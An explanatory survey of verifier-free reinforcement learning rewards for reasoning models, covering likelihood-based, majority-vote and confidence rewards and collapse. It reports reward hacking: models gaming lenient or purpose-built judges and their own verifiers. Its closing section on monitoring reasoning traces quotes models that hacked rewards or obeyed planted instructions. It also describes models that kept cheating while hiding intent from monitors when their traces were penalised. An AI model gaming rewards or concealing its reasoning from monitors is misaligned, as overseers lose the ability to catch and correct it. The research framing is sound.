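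Phan and colleagues interpret STaR as a biased approximation to the posterior average that gives hard questions too little weight. STaR also trains many times on one fixed set of traces. In their tests, the model nearly memorised these traces, so it produced the same ones in the next round and never solved some of the questions.

The paper's own method, TRICE, stores one reasoning trace per question. It first fills this memory with traces generated from a prompt that may include the answer. At each training step, the current model writes a new trace without seeing the answer, and the new trace replaces the stored one if it reaches the correct answer. The trainer then raises the probability of the stored correct traces. A refinement also lowers the probability of new traces that reach a wrong answer, which makes the updates less noisy as accuracy improves.

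The memory works as a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps in which each state depends only on the one before. When the trace doesn't completely determine the answer, the chain accepts a new trace with probability p(y|x,new) ÷ p(y|x,old), or always if this exceeds 1. In the two-trace example, it always accepts a move from B to A but accepts the reverse only one time in nine. In the long run it therefore holds A 90% of the time, which matches the posterior. In practice, the model changes during training, so the posterior changes too and the chain always lags behind it.

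In 2023, Phan and colleagues tested TRICE with PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model, on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, most of which had 150 training and 100 test questions. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before the prompt. Starting from worked examples that the model had written, TRICE reached 72.8% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for STaR and 64.6% for sampling traces afresh and keeping the correct ones. Training the model to answer without any reasoning reached 70.4%, so reasoning added only 2.4 percentage points on these tasks.

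Reasoning mattered much more on the word problems in GSM8K. TRICE scored 74.7% there, compared with 19.4% without reasoning, 53.5% for STaR and 58.6% for training on human-written solutions. Phan and colleagues suggest that imitating human solutions may teach style more than substance. Fresh sampling scored higher than TRICE on GSM8K, at 77.9%, so the evidence that the memory improves accuracy comes from BIG-Bench Hard.

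Hu and colleagues instead train the model to sample from the posterior. They use generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which are trained to produce each text with probability proportional to its reward. Their reward for a trace is p(z|x) · p(y|x,z), computed with the original pretrained model, which gives 0.45 for A and 0.05 for B. The posterior is this product divided by its sum over all traces, so a model that samples traces in proportion to the reward samples from the posterior without having to compute that sum. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends towards the highest-scoring trace and could end up writing only A, whereas a GFlowNet should still write B one time in ten. In their 2023 experiments with a 6-billion-parameter model, the method beat supervised fine-tuning by 10.9 points at telling subjective from objective text, with only ten labelled examples.

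### Scoring the model's ordinary traces

Later methods stopped trying to sample from the posterior. In LaTRO (2024), Chen and colleagues have the model write 16 traces per question in the ordinary way and reward each with log p(y|x,z), minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. This objective is a variational bound in which the model being trained serves as q. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 67.3% for Mistral-7B and from 76.8% to 80.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. On ARC-Challenge, which is multiple-choice, the average gain was only about one point. Chen and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best test accuracy, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

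JEPO, from Tang and colleagues, tightens the bound by averaging p(y|x,z) over several traces before taking the logarithm. If the model in the example writes two traces per question, it writes two A's with probability 0.25, one of each with probability 0.5, and two B's with probability 0.25. The expected logarithm is 0.25 × (−0.11) + 0.5 × (−0.69) + 0.25 × (−2.30) = −0.95, which is halfway between the one-trace bound of −1.20 and the exact value of −0.69, and larger groups close more of the gap.

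Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with JEPO and compared them with models trained on a correctness reward from a symbolic-algebra checker. On held-out MATH problems, JEPO with four traces matched the correctness reward, and the 70B JEPO model scored slightly higher, at about 70%. They then used a competition dataset where at least 40% of the answers could not be verified by the checker. Scores from the checker rose faster with the correctness reward, but JEPO did slightly better when a language-model judge could also accept answers the checker had rejected.

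The experiments on mathematical proofs had no correctness reward to compare JEPO with. JEPO made the reference proofs in the test set more probable than supervised fine-tuning did. Nobody graded proofs written by the models, so the result doesn't show that JEPO made the models better at writing proofs.

### Probability or log-probability

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, which returned to plain probability. It rewards a trace with p(y|x,z), so the average reward is the marginal p(y|x). The gradient of p(y|x) is p(y|x) times the gradient of its logarithm. VeriFree therefore gives A and B the same nine-to-one weighting as the posterior, using only the model's ordinary traces.

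The table compares the three objectives on the example. The last two columns show how strongly each objective trains the model to give y after each trace.

| Objective | Method | Value | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the marginal | Posterior sampling | −0.69 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Mean log-probability | LaTRO, JEPO with one trace | −1.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean probability | VeriFree | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

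The equal weights in the middle row are a problem when a trace is wrong. Zhou and colleagues imagine a trace that concludes there are 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. With the mean log-probability, training pushes the model toward 6 as strongly after this trace as after a sound one, which teaches it to disregard its reasoning. VeriFree scales that push by the probability the model already gives to 6 after the trace, which should be tiny.

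Plain probability gives hard questions less influence on training, because of the factor p(y|x). Raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to the objective, the same as raising it from 50% to 51%. With log probability, the first change adds 0.69 and the second 0.02. Phan and colleagues argue that a model trained on plain probability may give up on questions it can't yet solve. GRPO reduces this imbalance by rescaling the rewards within each question, but VeriFree doesn't rescale them.

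Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to train Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, with eight traces per question. They also trained the same models with a reward from a smaller model that judged whether each answer matched the reference. On MMLU-Pro, the 8B model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the judge. At 4B the scores were 63.5% and 63.0%, and at 1.7B they were 46.9% and 47.0%. VeriFree roughly matched the judge without needing a second model. The comparison isn't exact, because the judge's reward also included penalties for bad formatting and for answers of the wrong length.

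All the training answers in that experiment had fewer than seven tokens, so their probabilities didn't shrink to almost zero, as they do for long answers. A long answer can also be worded in many ways, so a model that can produce the right content may still give the reference wording a very low probability. Taking the logarithm keeps the values from vanishing, but a few improbable words can still dominate the sum.

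The averaging in *RLPR* makes the reward less sensitive to such words. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. But the average is not the probability of giving the answer, so the reward loses its link to the marginal. Averaging also penalizes a wrong key term no more than an unexpected synonym.

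*RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. Without that floor at zero, the subtraction would have no effect, since it is the same for every trace in the group and GRPO would cancel it. With the floor, every trace that scores lower than no reasoning gets the same score.

*RLPR* trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions. The model averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks with the paper's own reward, 52.6% with a rule-based correctness reward, and 49.4% with VeriFree. The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more persuasive, because Qwen models improve readily under almost any reward. Llama's score rose from 35.6% to 42.3% with the paper's reward, compared with 38.5% for the correctness reward.

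*NOVER* (2025) aims at longer answers, and its general reasoning data excludes references that are only a number, a word or a sentence. It scores a trace by the perplexity of the reference answer, which falls as the average log-probability per token rises. GRPO then receives only the rank of each trace within its group, so extreme values can't dominate. The formula also divides by a term that grows with the length of the trace. If two traces make the answer equally likely, the longer one therefore scores better, though a separate reward favors shorter traces. Over seven datasets that included story writing, social reasoning and translation, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.3% with NOVER, compared with 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 31.1% before training.

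### Credit for individual tokens

These rewards give a whole trace one score. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) also estimates which parts of the trace deserve the credit. It scores the trace by log p(y|x,z), then compares the probability the model gives each trace token with and without the answer y in the prompt. If the model were exactly conditioned on y, the ratio of these probabilities would, by Bayes' rule, be the factor by which the token multiplies the probability of y. Putting the answer in the prompt only approximates that conditioning, so the ratio is an estimate. The method limits the estimate's size so that it can shift credit between tokens but can't turn a reward into a penalty.

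Their experiment compares three rewards on Qwen2.5 with the same training data:

| Benchmarks | Before | Correctness | Log-probability | GeneralThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven in mathematics and science | 28.8 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 34.0 |
| Four in general knowledge | 31.2 | 34.6 | 36.4 | 37.0 |

The plain log-probability reward tied with the correctness reward in mathematics and science and scored 1.8 points higher in general knowledge. This supports the modest claim that a likelihood reward can replace a checker. The evidence for token-level credit is weaker. More than two-fifths of GeneralThinker's lead over the correctness reward in the first row comes from AMC23, where it solved three more of the 40 problems. It also had the best of the four scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but that score was 20.5%, and guessing among the usual four options would give 25%.

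### The known answer as an outside standard

Proponents' strongest claim is that a trace is rewarded for making a known answer more likely, so the standard comes from outside the model. When every response to a question is wrong, a likelihood reward favours the trace that made the right answer most likely, rather than the most confident response. Under VeriFree, a trace that makes the model 99% sure of a wrong answer can score at most 0.01. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* classes rewards that use a reference answer separately from those based only on the model's certainty, and warns that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

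An obvious objection is that the model grades its own work. *NOVER* replies that the model's probabilities only measure the distance to a fixed reference answer, which sets the standard and which the model can't change. Its experiments with outside judges support this. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the answers leniently, the trained model learned to write vague answers that passed. With a purpose-built verifier, it sometimes sketched the first steps and prompted the verifier to finish the calculation, which earned it undeserved rewards. Qwen2.5-7B ended at 3.8% accuracy with the lenient judge, 21.6% with a stricter one and 30.0% with the verifier, compared with 36.6% for NOVER.

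However, training with a reference answer can only reinforce traces that the model already writes. *NOVER* tested this with questions that rest on a false premise, such as what a character thought of a film that the others discussed while she was away. The right response is to say that the question has no answer. The 7B model scored 29.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 23.4% after training with NOVER, which had few such refusals to reinforce because the model rarely produced them.

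### Traces that help only the model

Although the answer comes from outside the model, the model being trained still computes p(y|x,z). A trace scores well if it raises the probability that this model assigns to the answer, whether or not a person could follow the trace. An abbreviation that is unintelligible to a person but triggers the right method would get the same reward as a full explanation with the same effect.

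Something close to this happened in *NOVER*. When the scorer supplying the reward didn't keep pace with the model, some runs produced long, garbled traces. In others the trace shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the subject of the problem. Regular updates to the scorer, the reward for brevity, and a rule that badly formatted responses receive no reward kept training stable for over 200,000 steps. Even so, as training went on, more traces stated facts or intermediate conclusions without working them out.

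The hidden-variable view partly protects readability. The posterior depends on p(z|x) as well as p(y|x,z), so a strange trace gets little weight even if it makes the answer certain. Hu and colleagues take p(z|x) from the original pretrained model, and LaTRO's penalty for drifting from the original model has a similar effect. VeriFree has no such penalty, so its traces only need to be likely under the current model, which may have moved far from ordinary prose.

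A model can also learn to produce the answer without relying on the trace. This happened when Phan and colleagues tried to train a second model, which could see the answer, to write traces that led to it. Some runs ended with empty traces. In others, the second model copied the first model's ordinary reasoning, including its mistakes, and added the correct answer at the end. In one run, the two models differed by only 0.61 nats over the reasoning but by 42.5 nats over the final answer, so a reader would have seen a plausible argument unrelated to the conclusion.

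JEPO has the same risk because part of its update trains the model to give y after any trace. Tang and colleagues gave this part very little weight for short answers, because at full weight it encouraged memorising. For proofs they needed full weight, because the trace was usually an outline and the model still had to learn to write the proof. One attempt to keep the trace relevant is to reward mutual information, which measures how much the trace and the answer depend on each other.

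Most of these experiments measured answers, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't formally evaluate the reasoning itself. *NOVER* did have people judge text written in place of the reasoning. The model wrote a story for autistic children, followed by an assessment of the story. The reference was a set of criteria for a good story, such as a clear structure and a positive tone. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 64.4% with this method, up from 50.8% with ordinary NOVER training, and human annotators who compared 100 examples preferred the new stories on every criterion. The reference here described what readers wanted from the text, whereas an ordinary reference answer gives only the conclusion that the reasoning should reach.

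## The case that confidence rewards only amplify what the model already believes

Confidence rewards and majority votes don't check a model's outputs against an outside standard, such as a reference answer. Critics conclude that these rewards can only make the model more likely to produce the outputs it already favoured, whether those are right or wrong.

### Sharpening and hidden knowledge

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask why training a model on its own outputs helps at all, since processing those outputs can't create information that the model lacks. They propose that a model may contain knowledge that is hard to extract. Computing the probability of a finished response is easy, but finding the model's most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no efficient general method is known. Training can do some of that search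 in advance and store the result in the weights.

This helps only if the probable responses are also good ones, which Huang and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In one check, the small model Phi3.5-Mini assigned noticeably higher probability to its correct solutions to MATH problems than to its wrong ones.

Their simplest self-reward is the response's log-probability under the original model. For any reward r with a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

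π\*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Setting r = log π_base raises each response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. If β = 1 and three responses start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they end at 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Their order never changes, and if the correct response starts as the least likely, it becomes even less likely.

### The majority-vote update

He and colleagues apply the same formula to a reward that changes as the model trains. Let p be the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer. These responses get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the formula multiplies the probability of each majority response by e^(1/β) and leaves the rest alone. Dividing by the new total gives

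p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The other answers now share 1 − p′, which is (1 − p) over the same denominator. Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ cancels the denominator and leaves

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and p = 0.60, the first update raises the odds from 1.5 to 4.1 and the probability to 0.80. The second raises the odds to 11.1 and the probability to 0.92. The calculation is the same whether or not the majority answer is right. Two updates raise accuracy on that question from 60% to 92% if the majority answer is right, but lower it from 40% to 8% if it is wrong and the right answer had the other 40%.

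The second multiplication assumes that the KL penalty now measures distance from the updated model. If the reference model stayed frozen, as in ordinary GRPO, the optimum would remain at 0.80. The difference matters little for He and colleagues' experiments, because most of them had no KL penalty. In the runs that had one, β was 0.005, so the multiplier was e^200 and the optimum was practically 1.

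Their theorem states that repeated updates drive p to 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that p rises at every update. A steady rise could still level off below 1, so the proof uses the stronger condition that each update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the optimum. When p is close to 1, each update then multiplies the remaining probability, 1 − p, by about 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). The theorem's rate, e^(−1/β), applies when η = 1, meaning every update reaches the optimum. With β = 1, each such update removes 63% of the remaining probability. If one gradient step covers only 1% of the distance, halving the remaining probability takes about 110 steps.

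GRPO also reinforces each majority response most strongly when the majority is weakest, which is when it is least reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows that if a fraction f of the group gives the majority answer, each of those responses has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). When two of eight responses agree and no other answer has more votes, each of the two gets +1.73. When seven agree, each gets only +0.38, and the one that disagrees gets −2.65. The paper's remedy is to reward no answer unless the votes are concentrated and one answer is clearly ahead. *JURY-RL* (2026) attributes the loss of entropy to strong majorities, where the few responses that still disagree get very large penalties.

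He and colleagues tested the assumption that the majority answer stays the same during training, using four problems and 1,024 samples per update. The majority answer never changed, and its probability, initially between 7% and 15%, rose to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. Their ordinary runs used eight samples, so the vote was much noisier.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, show how much that noise matters when two answers start with similar probabilities. In a simulated question with eight samples per update, the answer that started behind won in 30% of runs. Before training three language models on multiple-choice questions, they predicted which answers would win, and their predictions were more accurate than those of a logistic model fitted to the outcomes. Once an answer reached 95% probability, it stayed ahead in all 1,792 cases they followed further.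 So on close questions, training can make a model certain of an answer that it favoured only by chance in the first few updates.

### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with a majority-vote reward and once with a correctness reward. Early in training, the majority-vote model matched or beat the correctness-reward model on three sets of competition problems. Its reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell.

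He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples per problem, for majority voting and four confidence rewards. Some settings made a large difference. With majority voting, runs with 32 samples per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. A larger sample makes the vote more reliable, but they argue that it also strengthens the majority signal and so speeds up the sharpening. The KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

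They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that its timing depends on the model rather than on engineering choices. The evidence for this is good for majority voting but mixed for self-certainty. In their runs, training with self-certainty stayed stable regardless of the number of samples, but brought little improvement. However, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that with INTUITOR, the self-certainty method, validation accuracy on MATH fell to zero for both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct while self-certainty kept rising.

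To see what happens on individual problems, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 MATH500 problems, one at a time, rewarding the average log-probability of its responses. On 22, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already gave. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two others and from right to wrong on one. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the most confident of the eight samples was usually correct.

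These results fit the theory well, but the theory doesn't explain collapse. If the model settled on its first majority answer to every question, its accuracy would rise to that of the original model's majority vote and stay there. Some runs end far lower. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of rewards that agreed with the answer key fell to nearly zero by step 200. Sharpening alone would cause that only if the first majority answer had been wrong on nearly every problem.

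Other runs end far higher. After majority-vote training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved an average of 68.1% of them in a single attempt, while the original model's majority vote over 1,024 samples was right on only 50.8%. Both results suggest that training on one problem changes the answers to others.

### Three patterns of failure

The reward formula explains much of how a model fails. When He and colleagues rewarded the raw probability of a response, responses became shorter and shorter, as they had when Zhao and colleagues rewarded the summed log-probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003, so the model can raise its reward by stopping early.

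Rewards based on average entropy or average log-probability led models to repeat themselves, because predictable text raises the reward and a phrase becomes easier to predict each time it recurs. Suppose a response of 100 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.50. If the model adds 100 tokens of repeated text at −0.01 each, the average improves to about −0.26, although the solution is no better.

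Majority voting and self-certainty declined more gradually. A majority vote scores only the final answer, so padding or shortening the reasoning doesn't directly raise the reward. But the reward is highest when all the samples agree, even on a wrong answer, so errors can build up without any obvious change in the text.

The slow decline of self-certainty is harder to explain from its formula. He and colleagues suggest that comparing each distribution with a uniform one sharpens the model less aggressively. But self-certainty is still an average over tokens, so predictable padding should raise it too, as it did when Zhao and colleagues used a frozen scorer. The general version of He and colleagues' convergence argument doesn't cover self-certainty either, because it requires rewards that rise with a response's probability, and a very improbable response can still have high self-certainty.

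In programming, the pattern depended less on the formula. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that every confidence reward it tested cut responses from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while responses under a correctness reward still averaged about 5,300. The confidence rewards also made responses more repetitive. Responses probably shrank because long traces contain many uncertain passages, where the model tries an approach or changes course. Cutting those passages raises average confidence, as padding does, but it also removes much of the reasoning.

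### The number of training problems

Collapse also depends on how many problems the model trains on. He et al. used a majority-vote reward to train the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Repeating the 32-problem and 512-problem runs with three random seeds gave the same results.

The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose even when it was trained on 32 problems for which nearly all of its initial majority answers were wrong. It did become certain of its wrong answers to those problems.

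This makes the method fairly safe for test-time training, where the model is trained without labels on the small set of questions it has to answer. When He and colleagues did this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then held steady, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, and it was about twice that with 512 problems. That seems a modest difference to explain why one run is stable and the other collapses.

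Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes the threshold to parameters that problems share. Ding's mathematical model has N questions, each with two possible answers. Each question has its own parameter, and one shared parameter shifts all the answers in the same direction, as a preference for a certain number or format might. A question's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets a contribution from every question.

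Let p now be the probability of one of the two answers to a question. With three samples per vote, the average push on its log-odds is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is zero at p = 0.5, strongest at about 0.79, and falls back towards zero as p approaches 1. Between 0.21 and 0.79, a small shift towards one answer strengthens the push in that direction. A chance drift in the shared parameter can therefore reinforce itself within this range, but it dies away outside it.

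The result depends on a race. Each question has to become confident before the shared drift grows large enough to flip its answer. More questions slow the first process, because each gets a smaller share of the training, but they don't slow the drift. The critical number of questions is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · G)

where δ is the size of the initial drift, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, and G is the logarithm of the strongest push divided by the push at the start. For λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, G is ln(0.096/0.058), or about 0.51. Ding's simulations give a value of about 2.6 for the numerator, which puts the threshold at about 510 questions. The simulated threshold for these settings was 536.

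The initial majority answer was correct on 80% of the questions in these simulations. Accuracy stayed near 80% below the threshold, but above it the majority-vote reward went to 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%, because the model gave the same answer to every question. Models that started with more than 79% confidence never collapsed, even when Ding trained them ten times as long.

He and colleagues attribute collapse to confidence that doesn't match correctness, and they consider it inevitable. In Ding's model, by contrast, correctness doesn't determine whether a language model collapses. One that is right on most questions can collapse if there are enough questions, while one that is confidently wrong stays wrong but never collapses. The experiment with 32 wrong majorities fits Ding's account better. Both accounts are consistent with He and colleagues' finding that base models with higher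 entropy tend to collapse sooner.

Ding also trained small Transformers to compare sums of digits. A design that removed the shared direction prevented collapse in every run, and adding the direction back made collapse return, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The finding that confident models are safe from collapse didn't hold for these Transformers. One network started with G at 0.000, where the theory predicts no collapse, and still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Forecasts based on the initial networks were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, and the theory covers majority votes rather than rewards based on token probabilities.

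### Errors that cancel across problems

Shared parameters can also work in favour of label-free training. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much of the change in a model's output on a problem comes from that problem's own contribution to the batch. In batches of 64 or more, that share was below 1%. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and the damage depends on whether the errors from many problems push the model in the same direction.

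Wilson and colleagues found that, across five models, the expected update from majority-vote rewards pointed in the same direction as the expected update from correctness rewards, to within measurement error. They then deliberately corrupted the correct labels. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping 20% by a rule based on response length cut its cosine similarity with the correct update from about 1 to 0.29.

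Confidence rewards did worse than majority voting in the same test. On Qwen3-1.7B, the cosine was 0.997 for majority voting and 0.90 for INTUITOR, or 0.97 with a control for length. On two instruction-tuned Llama models, INTUITOR's cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79 even with that control. A confidence reward favours a certain kind of response on every problem, so its errors add up instead of cancelling. Evidence for majority voting therefore may not support confidence rewards.

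Wilson and colleagues also found that majority-vote training can correct wrong majorities. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 training steps on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would change. So the claim that such rewards only amplify existing answers is too strong for the model as a whole, even if it describes what happens on most problems when the model trains on each one alone.

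The correctness reward still did better, raising majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for the majority-vote reward. These runs were also too short to rule out later collapse. Errors from successive updates already accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would, which is compatible with the slow shared drift in Ding's model.

### Weak base models

If a model rarely produces a correct answer, rewards based on votes or confidence have little to amplify. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes under the same conditions. The table gives the models' scores on MATH500.

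| Model size | Before | Correctness | INTUITOR | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.4 | 33.8 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B | 3.8 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 64.4 | 59.6 | 63.8 |
| 7B | 58.2 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 73.6 |

The smallest model gained ten points from the correctness reward, so it did have some ability to bring out. Its confidence and its votes failed to identify the responses that showed it. Early in training, many of its groups contained no correct response at all, and the majority vote then rewarded a wrong one. (The 1.5B model's starting score of 3.8% is probably another formatting problem.)

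The scores also vary between research groups. In Roy and colleagues' tests, INTUITOR lowered the 3B model's GSM8K score from 73.3% to 26.6%. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 67.9% to 79.7% for the same model.

As a remedy, Roy and colleagues keep the majority vote but start with easy problems and skip any group in which no two responses agree. The 0.5B model then reached 32.8% on MATH500, close to the result with correct labels. Its GPQA score fell from 28.8% to 22.7%, though both figures are close to chance.

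He et al. propose the time to collapse as a measure of how promising a base model is. Under settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer tended to gain more from later training with a correctness reward. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the answer key, so a trainer without labels would need another way to detect it, even though they present the test as needing no labels.

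### More selective confidence rewards

Another approach is to keep the confidence signal but apply it more selectively. Lu and colleagues found that self-certainty varies widely between the tokens of a response, which is lost in the average. When they rewarded only the most certain tenth of the tokens, accuracy rose quickly and then fell sharply. Rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the gain.

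Their method, selective internal feedback (SIF), ranks the tokens of each response by self-certainty and compares responses at several points in the ranking. One response beats another if it is more certain at enough of these points. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others in its group, and 0 otherwise. Training leaves out responses that are too short to compare and groups in which every reward is the same.

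Wen and colleagues' method, VIGOR, uses a different signal. For each response, it calculates the size of the gradient of the response's average negative log-probability, which measures how strongly a training step on that text would change the model's weights. Smaller gradients earn higher rewards. Averaging over more tokens makes the gradient smaller, because the contributions of individual tokens partly cancel. In their data, the gradient's size fell from about 180 for responses of 250 tokens to about 90 for responses of 1,000. Wen and colleagues therefore multiply the size by the square root of the response's length, which makes the two figures nearly equal. Without this correction, responses grew much longer and accuracy collapsed.

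Lu and colleagues compared both methods on 12 math and science tests. They took the SIF scores from the end of training, but for the other methods they used the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which gives those methods an advantage.

| Model | Before | INTUITOR | VIGOR | Majority vote | SIF | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 21.6 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
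| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 41.9 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF beat INTUITOR on every model without relying on early stopping, so at least some of the collapse comes from how the training method uses confidence. SIF beat the correctness reward only on the Qwen models, which improve under many kinds of reward. On Llama, it gained 1.5 points and did worse than majority voting.

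VIGOR's results are less consistent. In Wen and colleagues' own tests, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics average to 69.8%, compared with 66.5% for INTUITOR and 67.1% for the correctness reward. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it left Llama worse than before training. VIGOR also partly rewards confidence, because it rewards small gradients, and at the model's output layer the gradient for a token shrinks towards zero as the token's probability approaches 1. The sharpening argument should therefore apply to VIGOR too.

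He and colleagues see more promise in rewards that include a real check. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had the model verify its own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. At around step 200, the model began to exploit its own verifier and the rewards became less accurate. The rewards later recovered, and final accuracy was higher than with the log-probability reward. The method's success depended on how well the model followed instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

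## The case for keeping rewards off the reasoning trace

Many researchers who work on AI oversight want developers to reward what a model does and leave the text of its reasoning unscored. Their concern is the reasoning itself, whereas critics of sharpening worry about the model's answers. The oversight researchers developed their argument against other rewards, mainly ones that penalize suspicious reasoning, but it would also apply to confidence rewards, even if those always raised accuracy and never led to collapse.

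### Why unscored traces are informative

Final answers are a poor place to look for signs of misconduct, because training rewards answers that people or other models approve of. Korbak and colleagues point out that the written reasoning of earlier chat models had the same weakness. Those models reasoned step by step only when prompted, and the steps were part of the output, so training had shaped the steps to look helpful and harmless. Reward usually affects a reasoning model's trace only through the answer, so the model isn't rewarded for making the trace look good to a reader. The trace can therefore contain things the model has learned to leave out of its answers, such as a plan to cheat.

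If the reasoning trace isn't scored, the reward doesn't favour a trace that looks innocent over one that doesn't. That explains why a trace might be candid, but not why people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues attribute this legibility to pretraining, which leaves a model with a strong tendency to use words as people do. A reward for correct answers does nothing to maintain that tendency, so an unscored trace may not stay legible. They cite earlier research in which models trained only on outcomes drifted away from readable English.

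Models are often blunt in their traces. Korbak and colleagues mention models that exploited flaws in their reward functions or obeyed instructions planted by an attacker, and whose traces included "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a monitor was far better at catching cheating on programming tasks when it could read the trace as well as the model's actions.

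The same work, by Bowen Baker and colleagues, supplies the best-known evidence against scoring traces. When they trained a model with strong penalties for flagged reasoning, it still cheated, but its traces mostly stopped disclosing the cheating. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this result in his essay *The Most Forbidden Technique*. OpenAI recommends against strong pressure on traces and urges extreme caution even with light pressure, because developers would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. A company that wants to show users presentable reasoning can have a second model summarize the trace instead of putting pressure on the trace itself.

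Korbak and colleagues are less absolute, and accept that rewards on the reasoning itself might make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. Some researchers now design rewards meant to make traces more informative. Korbak and colleagues think a developer could reasonably use a reward on the reasoning if it greatly improved a model's alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly. They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account, for example by going back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability falls during training.

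### Direct and indirect pressure

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can affect a reasoning trace. Direct pressure comes from a reward computed on the trace, such as a reward for brevity, valid steps, a particular style or avoiding offensive content. Indirect pressure affects the trace even though the reward never depends on its text.

Training can put pressure on the reasoning trace indirectly in several ways. A model uses the same weights to produce the trace and the answer, so training the answers to score well with a preference model (a model that predicts human ratings) can also change the style of the traces. If human raters see the traces, their opinion of the reasoning can affect how they rate the answers, and a reward model then learns from those ratings. Developers also read traces to find loopholes in their training tasks. If they close only the loopholes they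 find this way, the ones that remain are those that models exploit without mentioning them in the trace.

That last route is hard to avoid without ignoring the monitors altogether. Anthropic says in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that it doesn't train directly against its monitors but does sometimes act on what they flag. It tries to limit the resulting pressure by first finding the root cause of a problem. It then tests possible fixes on a separate evaluation, so that the monitors serve as a test set the model hasn't been tuned to pass.

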